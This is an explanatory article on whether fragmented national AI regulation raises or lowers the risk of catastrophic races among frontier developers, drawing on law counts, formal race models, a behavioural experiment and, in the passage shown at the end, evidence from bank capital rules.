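# Does regulatory fragmentation raise or lower the risk of catastrophic AI races?

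## What regulatory fragmentation and a catastrophic race are

Regulatory fragmentation means that different jurisdictions apply different, uncoordinated rules to the same activity. Governments now regulate artificial intelligence this way. Chee's *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* (2026) compares four regimes: the European Union has one general AI law, China issues a series of narrower regulations, the United States has state laws but no comprehensive national one, and Singapore relies mostly on voluntary frameworks. People disagree about whether fragmentation makes AI more or less dangerous, and mainly about how it affects competition between frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the time.

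### Three forms of fragmentation

The most familiar difference is strictness. From late 2027, a company that sells a "high-risk" system in the EU, such as a tool for sorting job applications, must build in activity logs and meet standards of accuracy and cybersecurity. Singapore leaves much of this to voluntary guidance.

Rules can also differ in subject matter, in which case neither set is simply stricter. Chinese rules ban AI-generated content that endangers national security and limit the time minors may spend with AI companions, while Colorado's law deals with automated decisions about people. A company could comply fully with one set without doing anything to comply with the other. This matters for catastrophic risk because a country may have many AI laws but none that covers a model that could help someone build a weapon.

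Finally, authorities can enforce similar rules differently. The EU's AI Act applies in every member state, but the states run their own regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products with a regulator's supervision and guidance. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) warns that companies will shop around among the sandboxes if national practice diverges.

Comparisons of legal texts cannot show that last kind of difference. *The Anatomy of AI Rules* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024), the most detailed comparison, broke the five AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, into 74 possible requirements and checked 11 rulebooks from seven jurisdictions against them. It found that governments stressed different principles, chose different requirements for the same principle, and differed in the details even when they chose the same requirement.

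Differences in legal wording can also make fragmentation look worse than it is. *SCITUS* (2026), a compliance framework built for Canada, maps 127 requirements from five jurisdictions and finds that the federal and provincial ones mostly cover the same things (risk assessment, transparency, a way to seek redress) in different legal language. One internal committee can satisfy several of them. Some reported conflicts are also not real. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) gives the example of a healthcare algorithm that meets strict EU data rules and may thereby violate US state laws that permit broader collection of biometric data, but those laws do not require the broader collection, so the developer can follow the EU rules in both places.

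### How much fragmentation there is

Counts of laws give a rough sense of scale. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 96 AI-related laws that G20 countries passed between 2016 and 2025, 11 of them in 2025. The United States passed 25, South Korea 17, and France and Japan 10 each. American states enacted another 150 in 2025. Giardini and Fritz, who counted much more broadly, found over 600 regulatory developments aimed at AI providers between January 2023 and June 2024.

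None of these numbers measures fragmentation directly. The G20 tally lists only one law for China, presumably because it covers enacted legislation and Chinese regulators do much of their work through their own measures. It has no row for the European Union. Stanford HAI also cautions that one major law can outweigh dozens of narrow ones.

The rules were still changing in 2026. In August the EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models, according to Buza and Vaithyanathan (2026) in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*. In September a mostly European group of governments adopted A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which asks for mandatory testing before release and common standards, and proposes exploring a new international institution. Buza and Yönt Gökcen (2026), in the next month's *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, list 20 governments and the EU as supporters. Also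 in September, China released version 3.0 of its own AI Safety Governance Framework.

Of the 96 national laws in the G20 tally, 70 come from countries other than the United States and China, and those countries train few of the leading models. The United States produced 64.5 per cent of the notable models of 2024 and China 24.2 per cent, according to figures in the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). A regulatory difference between these two countries therefore probably matters more to a race at the frontier than a dozen differences among countries with no frontier developer, which matter mainly as markets.

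### Races between companies and races between states

A catastrophic AI race is a competition to be first that leads developers or states to accept a higher chance of mass harm or loss of human control over AI. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which firms, laboratories or states may gain from reaching a technology first, and the same incentive pushes them to take more risk. Many races are not catastrophic because the harm they could cause is smaller.

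The pressure between companies is commercial. A developer that holds back a model for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, as Bengio and colleagues point out, and much of the harm from a bad release would fall on people who are neither the developer's customers nor its shareholders. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous participant revised their answers after reading other participants' comments, reasoning that competition can cause quite severe harms by leading developers to cut corners on safety and putting pressure on them to deploy.

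In a race between states, the prize is power or security. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed worse. No government is known to have made that choice. If the companies in a commercial race all work inside one country, its government could stop the race by imposing a common rule, one that binds every competitor, but no authority can impose such a rule on the United States and China.

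The commercial race and the race between states also intensify each other. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to jurisdictions with minimal oversight, and that even modest compliance requirements could harm American national security. OpenAI, a competitor in the commercial race, is citing the race between states as a reason for lighter rules at home. It has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its prediction could still be right.

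### What a rule attaches to, and who can avoid it

Regulatory arbitrage means moving or restructuring an activity, without changing its substance, so that it falls under laxer rules. How easy this is depends on what the rule applies to.

A place-based rule applies to what is done inside a territory, such as training a model there. For example, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in autumn 2026 that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the United Kingdom, and that the country had in effect already banned superintelligence (Breese 2026, *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*). Even if he is right about the law, the ban would cover only development in Britain, and a company could train the same model somewhere else.

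A market-access rule applies to whatever is sold in a territory, wherever the developer made it. China, for instance, requires providers to register a service before launching it to the public if regulators think it could shape public opinion, even if the model was trained abroad.

Suppose complying with place-based rules costs a developer *c* at home and *c′* abroad, and moving costs *m*. The developer gains by moving only if *c* − *c′* > *m*. For frontier AI, *m* includes the cost of finding compute elsewhere, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. The only legal way to avoid a market-access rule is to stop selling in that market, so a developer gains by leaving only if compliance costs more than the profit it would otherwise make there. A rule can therefore be much more expensive in a large market than in a small one before developers leave.

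It also matters whether rules overlap or are alternatives. A developer must satisfy all overlapping rules, so a company that offers a chatbot in both the EU and China has to meet the labelling requirements of both. With alternative rules, the developer can choose which regime to follow, as with the European sandboxes. If three regulators require 10, 20 and 40 days of testing before a release, a developer tests for 40 days when the rules overlap and the tests can run side by side. It tests for 10 days when the rules are alternatives and moving is free. The average requirement is about 23 days in both cases, so it doesn't predict how long the developer will test.

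So the same three laws can produce the strictest result or the laxest, depending on whether the developer can choose among them. Much of the disagreement about fragmentation comes from people considering only one of these situations.

### The argument that fragmentation raises risk

*The AI Governance Arbitrage*, a March 2026 United Nations University essay by Tshilidzi Marwala, compares AI developers to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles along the coast. The argument has four steps.

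1. Rules differ in cost. Safety audits, testing periods and reporting duties take money and time, and some jurisdictions demand more of them than others.
2. Development can move. A developer that finds the rules too burdensome can train its models where they are lighter, or a rival already working there can grow in its place.
3. Governments respond by loosening. To keep or attract developers, they weaken their rules or decline to write new ones.
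4. The result is less safety at the frontier. The most capable models come from developers who take fewer precautions than they would have taken under a common rule.

The second step covers both relocation and leakage. Leakage is the share of a rule's effect that is undone because the activity grows elsewhere, whether the original company moves or a foreign competitor expands. If a rule prevents 100 units of risky training in one country and 30 extra units then appear abroad, leakage is 30 per cent and 70 per cent of the reduction survives. Total activity rises only if leakage exceeds 100 per cent, although less leakage could still raise the danger if the work shifts to much more careless developers.

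The third step also doesn't strictly depend on the second. A government may loosen its rules because it fears that firms will leave, even if they never would have. This is one form of regulatory competition, in which governments change their rules to attract or keep firms. Such competition can also lead to stricter rules, if firms or their customers value a trusted regulator.

Marwala adds that large companies can afford lawyers for dozens of regulatory regimes while small ones cannot, and that fragmentation therefore entrenches the dominant firms. That may well be bad for the market, but it is less clear that it makes a race worse, since it also means fewer companies in the race.

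### The argument that fragmentation lowers risk

The opposing case can be set out in the same form.

1. Strict rules spread through markets. Developers want to sell in large, strict markets, and they may find it cheaper to build one compliant product for the world than to maintain several.
2. Several regulators catch different errors. A flaw that one authority misses, or chooses to ignore, may come to light in another.
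3. Experiments show which rules work. When governments try different approaches, others can copy the successes and avoid the failures.
4. The result is more safety at the frontier. Developers end up under better rules, and more scrutiny, than a single early settlement would have given them.

Some people who want more coordination overall support parts of this. Bengio and colleagues list regulatory arbitrage among the problems that call for international cooperation, but count reduced experimentation among the drawbacks of that cooperation. They also warn that acting early on thin evidence can entrench ineffective rules, and an ineffective worldwide rule would be entrenched everywhere. Giardini and Fritz treat divergence as a chance for governments to learn from one another.

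Ten regulators who all rely on the same company's test results provide closer to one independent check than ten. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, observes that too few institutions can test frontier AI on their own, and that governments risk depending on the companies for their evidence. The essay argues for distributed oversight modeled on the internet, where separate bodies handle technical standards and network addresses. Those bodies use common standards and coordinate with each other, so the essay supports cooperation among many regulators rather than fragmentation.

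Learning by experiment works only when failures are visible and the world can recover from them. A government that finds a labelling rule useless can repeal it, but it may not be able to undo the harm if a rule against losing control of an AI system turns out to be too weak.

Both arguments can be true at the same time, of different rules. A strict rule on sales might spread abroad while a strict rule on training drives training elsewhere. Both arguments also depend on what fragmentation is compared with. A patchwork looks dangerous compared with a strong common rule that everyone obeys, but it may look rather good compared with a weak common rule or years of negotiation with no rule in place.

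### What evidence could settle it

Compliance budgets and release delays can show whether some rules are more burdensome than others. Counting laws can't show this, since a long statute may be easy to obey. Finding out whether development can move elsewhere requires records of where an activity took place before and after a restriction, and an estimate of what would have happened without it. Older industries are useful here because they have had decades to move.

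Legislative history can help show whether governments loosen their rules to compete for firms, but their motives are difficult to separate. Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a narrower one after industry complaints and federal threats to withhold funding, and only the complaints resemble competition for firms. A strict rule has spread if companies also follow it where it does not apply. This happens when a developer tests its models for Europe and ships the same tested models everywhere, but not when it delays or strips down its European product.

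To show that several regulators catch different errors, we need cases in which one authority found an error that another had missed. Showing that regulatory experiments are valuable requires measured results and evidence that a second government then acted on them.

Safety at the frontier is hard to observe directly. Testing time, safeguards and reported incidents are partial substitutes, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate a rate. Formal models can show which assumptions lead to which results. For example, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) draws on earlier work showing that the value of arriving first can weaken safety incentives.

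Seven cases supply most of the evidence: banking, biotechnology, data centres, frontier computing, the EU AI Act, the American states and the federal government, and the United States and China. The same five questions apply to each.

1. What did the rule restrict? The answer includes whether the rule was place-based or attached to market access, and whether firms could choose among regimes.
2. What moved, and how much? Announcements and threats to leave do not count as movement.
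3. How did other regulators respond? They may have loosened, tightened, copied the rule or done nothing.
4. What closed the gap, if anything did? Candidates include a common rule, a market-access rule, and control of a chokepoint, which is an input that few suppliers control and that a government can therefore withhold.
5. How far does the lesson carry over to frontier AI? A bank can rebook a loan in another country in an afternoon, and a data centre needs a power supply.

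## What models of races predict when a rule does not bind everyone

Most formal models of AI races contain no laws or regulators. They include a few competitors, a reward for arriving first and some way in which speed adds danger, and are used to work out what each competitor would do given what the others do. In several, "fragmentation" means an industry divided among more firms, not a world divided among more legal regimes. The two need not go together. Ten frontier developers in one country would be a fragmented industry under a single law, and a concentrated industry of two developers would be under two laws if each were in a different country.

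The models are still relevant to legal fragmentation because they show how a race changes when every competitor follows the same limit, and some also show what happens when only one does. A border matters here when it stops a rule from binding every competitor. If the rule doesn't bind a lab abroad, the result depends on how that lab responds when the others slow down.

### Why competitors cut back on safety

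Much of this work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a level of precautions *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). A team's score is its capability minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

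A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, and 0 after any disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its precautions by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so its expected gain is *seε*/*µ*. The cut also adds danger in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happen one time in *n*, so its expected loss is *ε*/*n*. In equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice, the gain equals the loss. The level of precautions is therefore *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or full precautions if the formula exceeds 1.

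With *µ* and *e* both at 1, the probability of disaster is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. In this version, extra teams raise the risk by making each team less likely to win, so each has less to lose by making its own victory more dangerous. They don't make winning more tempting. When enmity (*e*) falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions and the risk for five teams drops to 60 per cent.

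Adding competitors can raise or lower the risk. If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', only weak teams cut corners. With *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 per cent. With *µ* = 6, where skill matters much more than corner-cutting, the same change lowers the risk from 2.1 to 0.5 per cent, because the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

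Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race is safest when nobody knows anyone's capability. But in a later study of races between states, *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects on risk, so it can make a race safer or more dangerous. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

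A rule that made every team take full precautions would remove the danger in the 2013 model without changing who wins, since every score would fall equally. This is the basic case for a common rule, because each team would accept a limit that binds everyone but would not adopt it alone.

### What a common rule could achieve

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, quantifies a similar argument. The model starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. Safety research gets 5 per cent, and the rest is used to serve customers. Slower progress gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability, but it also keeps dangerous models in use for longer.

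A lab's payoff has three factors:

*U* = exp(−*H*) × exp(−*rT*) × (*Πp* + *B*)

The first factor is the probability that no catastrophe happens, where *H* is the total danger from all the labs' research over the period. A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's payoff. The second factor discounts the payoff at a monthly rate *r* over the *T* months the lab takes to arrive. The last factor is the lab's expected reward at the end, which is a basic value *B* plus a commercial prize *Π* multiplied by the lab's chance *p* of winning it. Arriving earlier raises *p*.

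From this Gan derives a hurdle, which is the reduction in danger that would persuade a lab to accept one more month of delay. For *N* racing labs it is *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*, with two parts:

- *Nr* is the cost of waiting. A month's delay costs the lab *r*, set at 0.25 per cent. But with three labs, each one's research produces only a third of the total danger, so a lab that slows down alone gets only a third of the benefit that it would get if all three slowed. That triples the hurdle, to 0.75 per cent.
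- *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* is the pull of the prize. *κ* measures how much a head start counts, and at the fitted value of 0.075 a year's lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. *N* − 1 is the number of rivals from whom the lab could take the prize. *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake, here one half. Together they come to 7.5 per cent.

So a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it reduces cumulative danger by at least about 8.3 per cent, which is 33 times the 0.25 per cent (*r*) required when a common rule sets one speed for all three labs. The threshold is lower under a common rule because slowing down then reduces the whole danger at once, and some lab wins the prize at any speed.

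| Scenario | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

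These results describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs would spend half their compute on capability research and set *κ* to produce that share. We can therefore use the model to work out how much difference a common rule would make if labs raced that fast for these reasons, but not to predict how fast real labs will race. When Gan starts from a 25 per cent catastrophe probability instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent, a reduction of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main scenario.

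The results depend even more on the assumption that delay improves safety. If safety researchers learned nothing during the extra months, slowing down would only lengthen the time at risk, and in the model neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down. The 6 per cent figure deserves less weight if safety research makes little progress until more capable models exist. A government is also more likely to impose a one-year delay than a four-year one, and almost half the scenarios in the 12-month row still end in catastrophe.

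A common rule also has to cover speed, not just safety work. If every lab must raise the share of compute it uses for safety from 5 to 25 per cent but may still go as fast as it likes, the labs put the remaining 75 per cent into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 54 per cent. With the same share for safety and a common speed, it falls to 4 per cent. Gan draws the same conclusion about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that covers safety controls and audits but not speed.

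In the model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the same pace as under a common rule on speed. Real releases are late and incomplete, and they also reach foreign competitors, whom the model does not include.

### A rule that covers only some of the competitors

In Gan's model of three labs, when only one lab cuts its capability research to 0.06 per cent of compute, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction achieved when all three labs follow the rule. The results are similar under a milder limit of 5 per cent, where the probability is 65 per cent if one lab complies and 40 per cent if all three do.

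In this example, no research leaks from the restrained lab to the unrestrained ones, which even slow down somewhat. The rule achieves little because the labs outside it were already producing most of the danger. The case against a national rule therefore doesn't have to depend on relocation, since a rule can leave most of the risk in place without any leakage.

We can extend the comparison with the model's formula, in which total danger is the average of the three labs' dangers. For simplicity, we assume that labs outside the rule continue at full speed, which gives the results below.

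| Labs that the rule covers | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| One of three | 61% |
| Two of three | 39% |
| All three | 6% |

Covering the first lab cuts the risk of catastrophe by 14 percentage points, the second by 22 and the third by more than 30. One reckless lab is enough to cause a catastrophe, so restraining a lab does less good while others remain reckless. If this is roughly right, covering the last developer matters most, and a government with two of the three leading labs in its territory could reduce the risk a lot by acting alone, but not nearly as much as a rule covering all three.

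Partial rules work better in the 2013 model. If two teams don't know their capabilities, *µ* = *e* = 1, and a rule requires only one of them to take full precautions, its rival doesn't need to take as much risk to win. The rival's best choice of *s* rises from 0.5 to about 0.82. The probability of disaster falls from 50 to 12 per cent, which is about three-quarters of the reduction a common rule would achieve. The restrained team wins only a third of the time instead of half, but its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.33 because its victories no longer end in disaster.

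*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also models commitment by individual firms, which divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If one firm convincingly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, according to an account of the work by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists teach. That may leave every firm better off.

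In Gan's model, whether rivals slow down in response to a small act of restraint depends on the size of the prize. They slow down if *Π*/*B* is greater than *N*(*N* − 2), where *N* is the number of labs, and speed up if it is smaller. When a competitor falls back, a lab has a better chance of winning and thus more to lose from a catastrophe, but it may also gain more from a further push. For two labs the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. For three it is 3, which is also the value of *Π*/*B* in the main scenario. For four it is 8, so with the same prize the others would speed up a little. Whether rivals would exploit a country's restraint therefore depends on conditions that nobody has measured for frontier AI.

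### More firms, or fewer

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model fragmentation as a fixed pool of resources spread over more firms, and find that this spreading shifts resources from safety to speed. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they race even though reaching artificial general intelligence (AI that can do a wide range of cognitive work at or above human level) has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda's explanation is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

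In Gan's model, each new lab brings its own compute, and more labs still make the race worse. The exception is that individual labs may race less hard as their number grows if each new lab adds its own danger instead of a smaller share of a fixed total. Even then, the total risk rises in the cases Gan calculated.

Legal fragmentation could raise or lower the number of firms. Marwala argues that the cost of complying with many regimes favours the largest developers. If that leaves fewer developers, risk falls in these models. In Gan's, it falls from 75 to 53 per cent when three labs become two. A government that responds to foreign rules by sponsoring a national champion would add a competitor, which raises risk in these models. A safety-focused public project may be an exception, since Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that cautious public entry can improve matters in some circumstances.

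The number of firms also affects whether limits on compute help. Giving each firm more resources raises the risk of disaster when the number of firms is above the critical number, but lowers it when the number is below, because firms then spend some of the resources on safety. A government that restricts compute for an industry of two or three firms could therefore make the industry less safe, even if the limits slow it down.

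### Restraint without a common rule

In the models discussed so far, each competitor chooses its speed or precautions once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed or pause at any time and respond to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate *g*, slower than a firm's top speed of 1. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge.

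A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's. The outcome depends on how large the hazard of racing is:

- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and permanent restraint is not.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, the firms may end up racing or keeping to the safe pace. Either is an equilibrium.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, restraint is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

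With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a hazard of 0.9, where both firms would prefer mutual restraint. But if the leader expects its rival to race whatever happens, it earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing. That difference of about 1.5 per cent is enough to keep the race going, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.

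In Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater danger makes firms more cautious, whereas Gan's labs race towards a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. One reason is that Fudenberg and Koh's firms can reward restraint and punish its absence. Another is that only the leading firm's position creates danger in their model, so a leader that pauses can remove much of the risk by itself, while each of Gan's labs controls only a third of the risk.

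This gives defenders of fragmentation a better argument than they usually make. Two governments with separate laws might keep their developers to a similar pace without a common rule if each expects the other to respond to a breach. Fudenberg and Koh suggest their results might apply to competition between the United States and China, although they model profit-seeking firms.

Such restraint is fragile when progress is secret. If a rival sees new capabilities only after a delay of *L*, a firm that breaks the safe pace gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before anyone can react. With *g* = 0.5 and a six-month delay, the lead is three months of progress at top speed. At intermediate hazards, restraint lasts only if the delay is short enough, so verification matters to any agreement between states. Information is useful here because competitors can act on what they see, whereas Armstrong and colleagues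 found it dangerous because it showed teams how close their rivals were. A government's ability to respond to a rival's progress therefore probably matters more than whether it knows about that progress.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) looks at a later decision, when to release a finished product. Two firms can release now, or test for one period and then decide. The first to release keeps the larger share of the market if its product turns out to be safe. This can lead both firms to release too early, which is more likely when their technologies are similar.

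Similarity matters because a head start is valuable only if the rival's product is also safe. If each product has a 30 per cent chance of being unsafe, both are safe 49 per cent of the time when the risks are independent and 70 per cent of the time when they are identical. With identical risks, each firm expects to face a working competitor more often, so it has more reason to release first. In some cases both firms would wait if each expected the other to, and they release early only because each fears the other will get the head start.

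In this model, competition can also cause too much delay. When testing is poor and the technologies are similar, a firm may prefer to let its rival go first and learn from the result. But the model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does more harm. That assumption is reasonable for a faulty chatbot but much less so for an AI system that has escaped human control.

Choi and colleagues conclude that direct regulation such as the EU AI Act may be justified where liability and competition policy can't remove the incentive to release early. Such a rule in only one market would leave some of that incentive in place, because a developer could still establish its lead in other markets.

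### How people behave in a race

The models assume that competitors calculate their best response. *International Races for Risky Technologies*, a 2022 draft, is a theoretical study of how a state's position in a race affects the risks it takes. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested a similar question with real people.

The analysis covers 338 participants, recruited online, who played in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round a player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. A game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. The player who had gone further won a prize worth £2.

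Unsafe choices put only the winner at risk, or both players if they tied. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of losing all their earnings from the game, depending on the group. The chance was half as large for a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time.

The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, and that their appetite for risk would affect how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time in both groups, and 64 per cent of the time in the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later. A larger penalty therefore had some effect between 10 and 60 per cent, but not between 60 and 90.

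The opponent's behaviour was a better predictor. In a regression that included both players' previous moves and their positions, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. This analysis was unplanned, and a player's earlier moves also influence the opponent's, so the figure does not isolate cause and effect. The difference is still large, and it fits the idea that unsafe behaviour spreads from one competitor to another.

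The evidence for the finding in the title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but this result was statistically significant only in a version of the analysis that also accounted for the player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimate was in the opposite direction. The game also had no shared catastrophe, since a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, and the researchers never varied the amount of competition. The study gives some reason to think that a developer outside a rule can make those bound by it less cautious, but it provides little evidence about how companies or governments would act if the losses fell on everyone.

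### Illustration: when a developer would move

In the race models, competitors do not relocate. To include relocation, we need to extend the earlier comparison between compliance savings and moving costs. A developer gains by moving when its compliance savings exceed the sum of its moving costs, the profits it loses in markets it can no longer serve, and the value of the inputs it can no longer get.

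In an example with invented numbers, a developer would spend $1.5 billion on compliance over five years at home and $0.5 billion abroad, so moving would save $1 billion. But moving would also cost $1.2 billion: $400 million for new premises and staff, $300 million in lost sales, and $500 million from slower access to advanced chips. The developer therefore stays. If a foreign government offers a $300 million subsidy, the cost of moving falls to $900 million and the developer leaves. Without loosening the rule, the home government could still keep the developer by making the move more expensive, for instance by restricting chip exports or applying the rule to anything sold at home.

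A testing rule may hurt a lab in a race more by delaying it than by adding compliance costs. Suppose three labs are level and the rule delays one of them by six months. With Gan's fitted value of *κ*, that lab's chance of winning falls from 33 to 24 per cent. If the prize were worth $100 billion, the delay would reduce the lab's expected winnings by about $9 billion, far more than any plausible bill for lawyers and auditors.

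But moving also takes time. If the lab needs a year to rebuild its computing capacity abroad, its chance of winning falls to 17 per cent, so it should stay and do the tests. If the rule instead adds six months to each of three successive models, the total delay of eighteen months would leave the lab with a chance of about 11 per cent, and moving would be worth it. A single long delay may therefore be less likely to make a lab relocate than a shorter one that recurs with every release. Neither kind of delay would slow a rival that was abroad from the beginning.

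### Illustration: three regulators who each miss some dangers

Simple arithmetic also illustrates the opposite argument, that several regulators catch different errors. Suppose each regulator that reviews a dangerous AI system misses the danger 30 per cent of the time. If three regulators review the same system and their errors are independent, the probability that all three miss the danger is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent.

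Now suppose there are three dangerous systems, one in each country, and each gets a single review. The probability that at least one escapes detection is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 66 per cent. The regulators are as numerous and as good as in the case where the rules overlap, but here each one reviews only its own country's developer.

The result is just as bad for a single system if its developer can apply to all three regulators and needs only one approval, because at least one of them misses the danger 66 per cent of the time. When one approval is enough, each additional regulator gives the developer another chance to find one that makes a mistake.

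Regulators' errors are rarely independent, as the history of bank capital rules shows. The middle column below assumes that all three regulators share one verdict half the time and judge independently the rest of the time.

| Arrangement | Independent errors | Half shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system, three reviews: all miss the danger | 2.7% | 16% | 30% |
| Three systems, one review each: at least one slips through | 66% | 48% | 30% |
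| One system, one approval out of three is enough: it slips through | 66% | 48% | 30% |

Shared errors remove most of the benefit of overlapping reviews. They improve the other two results, but with three separate systems and fully shared errors, the failures that remain, though less likely, let all three systems through together.

Regulators also differ in quality. If three regulators miss 10, 30 and 50 per cent of dangers, the average is still 30 per cent. When all three must review a system independently, they all miss a given danger only 1.5 per cent of the time. If the developer can choose one reviewer and picks the laxest, the danger gets through 50 per cent of the time. The developer may end up with the laxest regulator without looking for a careless one, because the laxest is probably also the fastest and cheapest.

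Overlapping reviews reject more safe systems than a single review would. If each of the three regulators independently rejects 10 per cent of safe systems, at least one of them will reject a safe system 27 per cent of the time. That may be acceptable for a product that could cause a catastrophe, but it would not be for most AI products.

The 2.7 per cent figure also depends on one regulator's objection stopping the system everywhere. If a regulator can only refuse access to its own market, the developer can still release the system in the other two, unless their regulators act on the warning or the developer decides that release isn't worthwhile without the third market. If the system causes harm inside the lab, before the developer submits it for review, all three reviews come too late.

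## Banks and capital rules

Banks have long worked under different national rules and moved business between jurisdictions. Economists have measured what happened when one country became stricter than its neighbours. Since 1988 most large economies have also shared a minimum standard, so banking offers evidence about both fragmentation and common rules.

### Why a lower requirement attracts business

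A bank funds its loans partly with money it owes, such as deposits and bonds, and partly with capital, which is mostly its shareholders' money. If borrowers default, the shareholders lose first. A capital requirement is the minimum amount of capital a bank must have. The basic international minimum is 8 per cent of risk-weighted assets, a total in which assets that regulators consider safer count for less. A $100 million loan with a 100 per cent weight needs $8 million of capital, and one with a 50 per cent weight needs $4 million.

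Banks treat capital as an expensive way to fund themselves. Debt has tax advantages, and investors who can't fully judge a bank's condition tend to suspect that a bank selling new shares is in trouble. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, review the evidence that capital is costly but note that some economists doubt the cost is large.

Suppose capital costs a bank 6 percentage points a year more than debt. If the bank must hold capital equal to 11 per cent of a $100 million loan and its competitor only 8 per cent, the bank pays $180,000 a year more to fund the loan. The competitor can therefore offer an interest rate 0.18 percentage points lower. A company borrowing $100 million would probably notice the difference, though a household might not.

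Two banks in the same country can face different capital requirements because of their legal form. A foreign bank's subsidiary is a separate company and follows the host country's capital rules, while a branch is part of the parent bank and follows the rules of the parent's home country. Borrowers can then switch to a lender with a lower requirement without any bank having to move.

### Britain's stricter rules and the foreign branches

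Between 1998 and 2007, Britain's Financial Services Authority set a separate minimum capital ratio for each bank, while most other countries required 8 per cent of every bank. The British minimums ranged from 8 to 23 per cent and averaged 10.8, which made the policy close to an experiment. Aiyar and colleagues counted 132 changes in the requirements and compared 104 banks subject to them with 173 foreign branches that were not.

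Such a study is hard to interpret because a regulator may raise a bank's capital requirement when its loans are going bad, and the bank might have cut its lending anyway. But the British regulator mostly looked at organisation, systems and reporting procedures, and changes in a bank's loan losses did not predict changes in its requirement. It is therefore fairly plausible that the changes in requirements caused the changes in lending.

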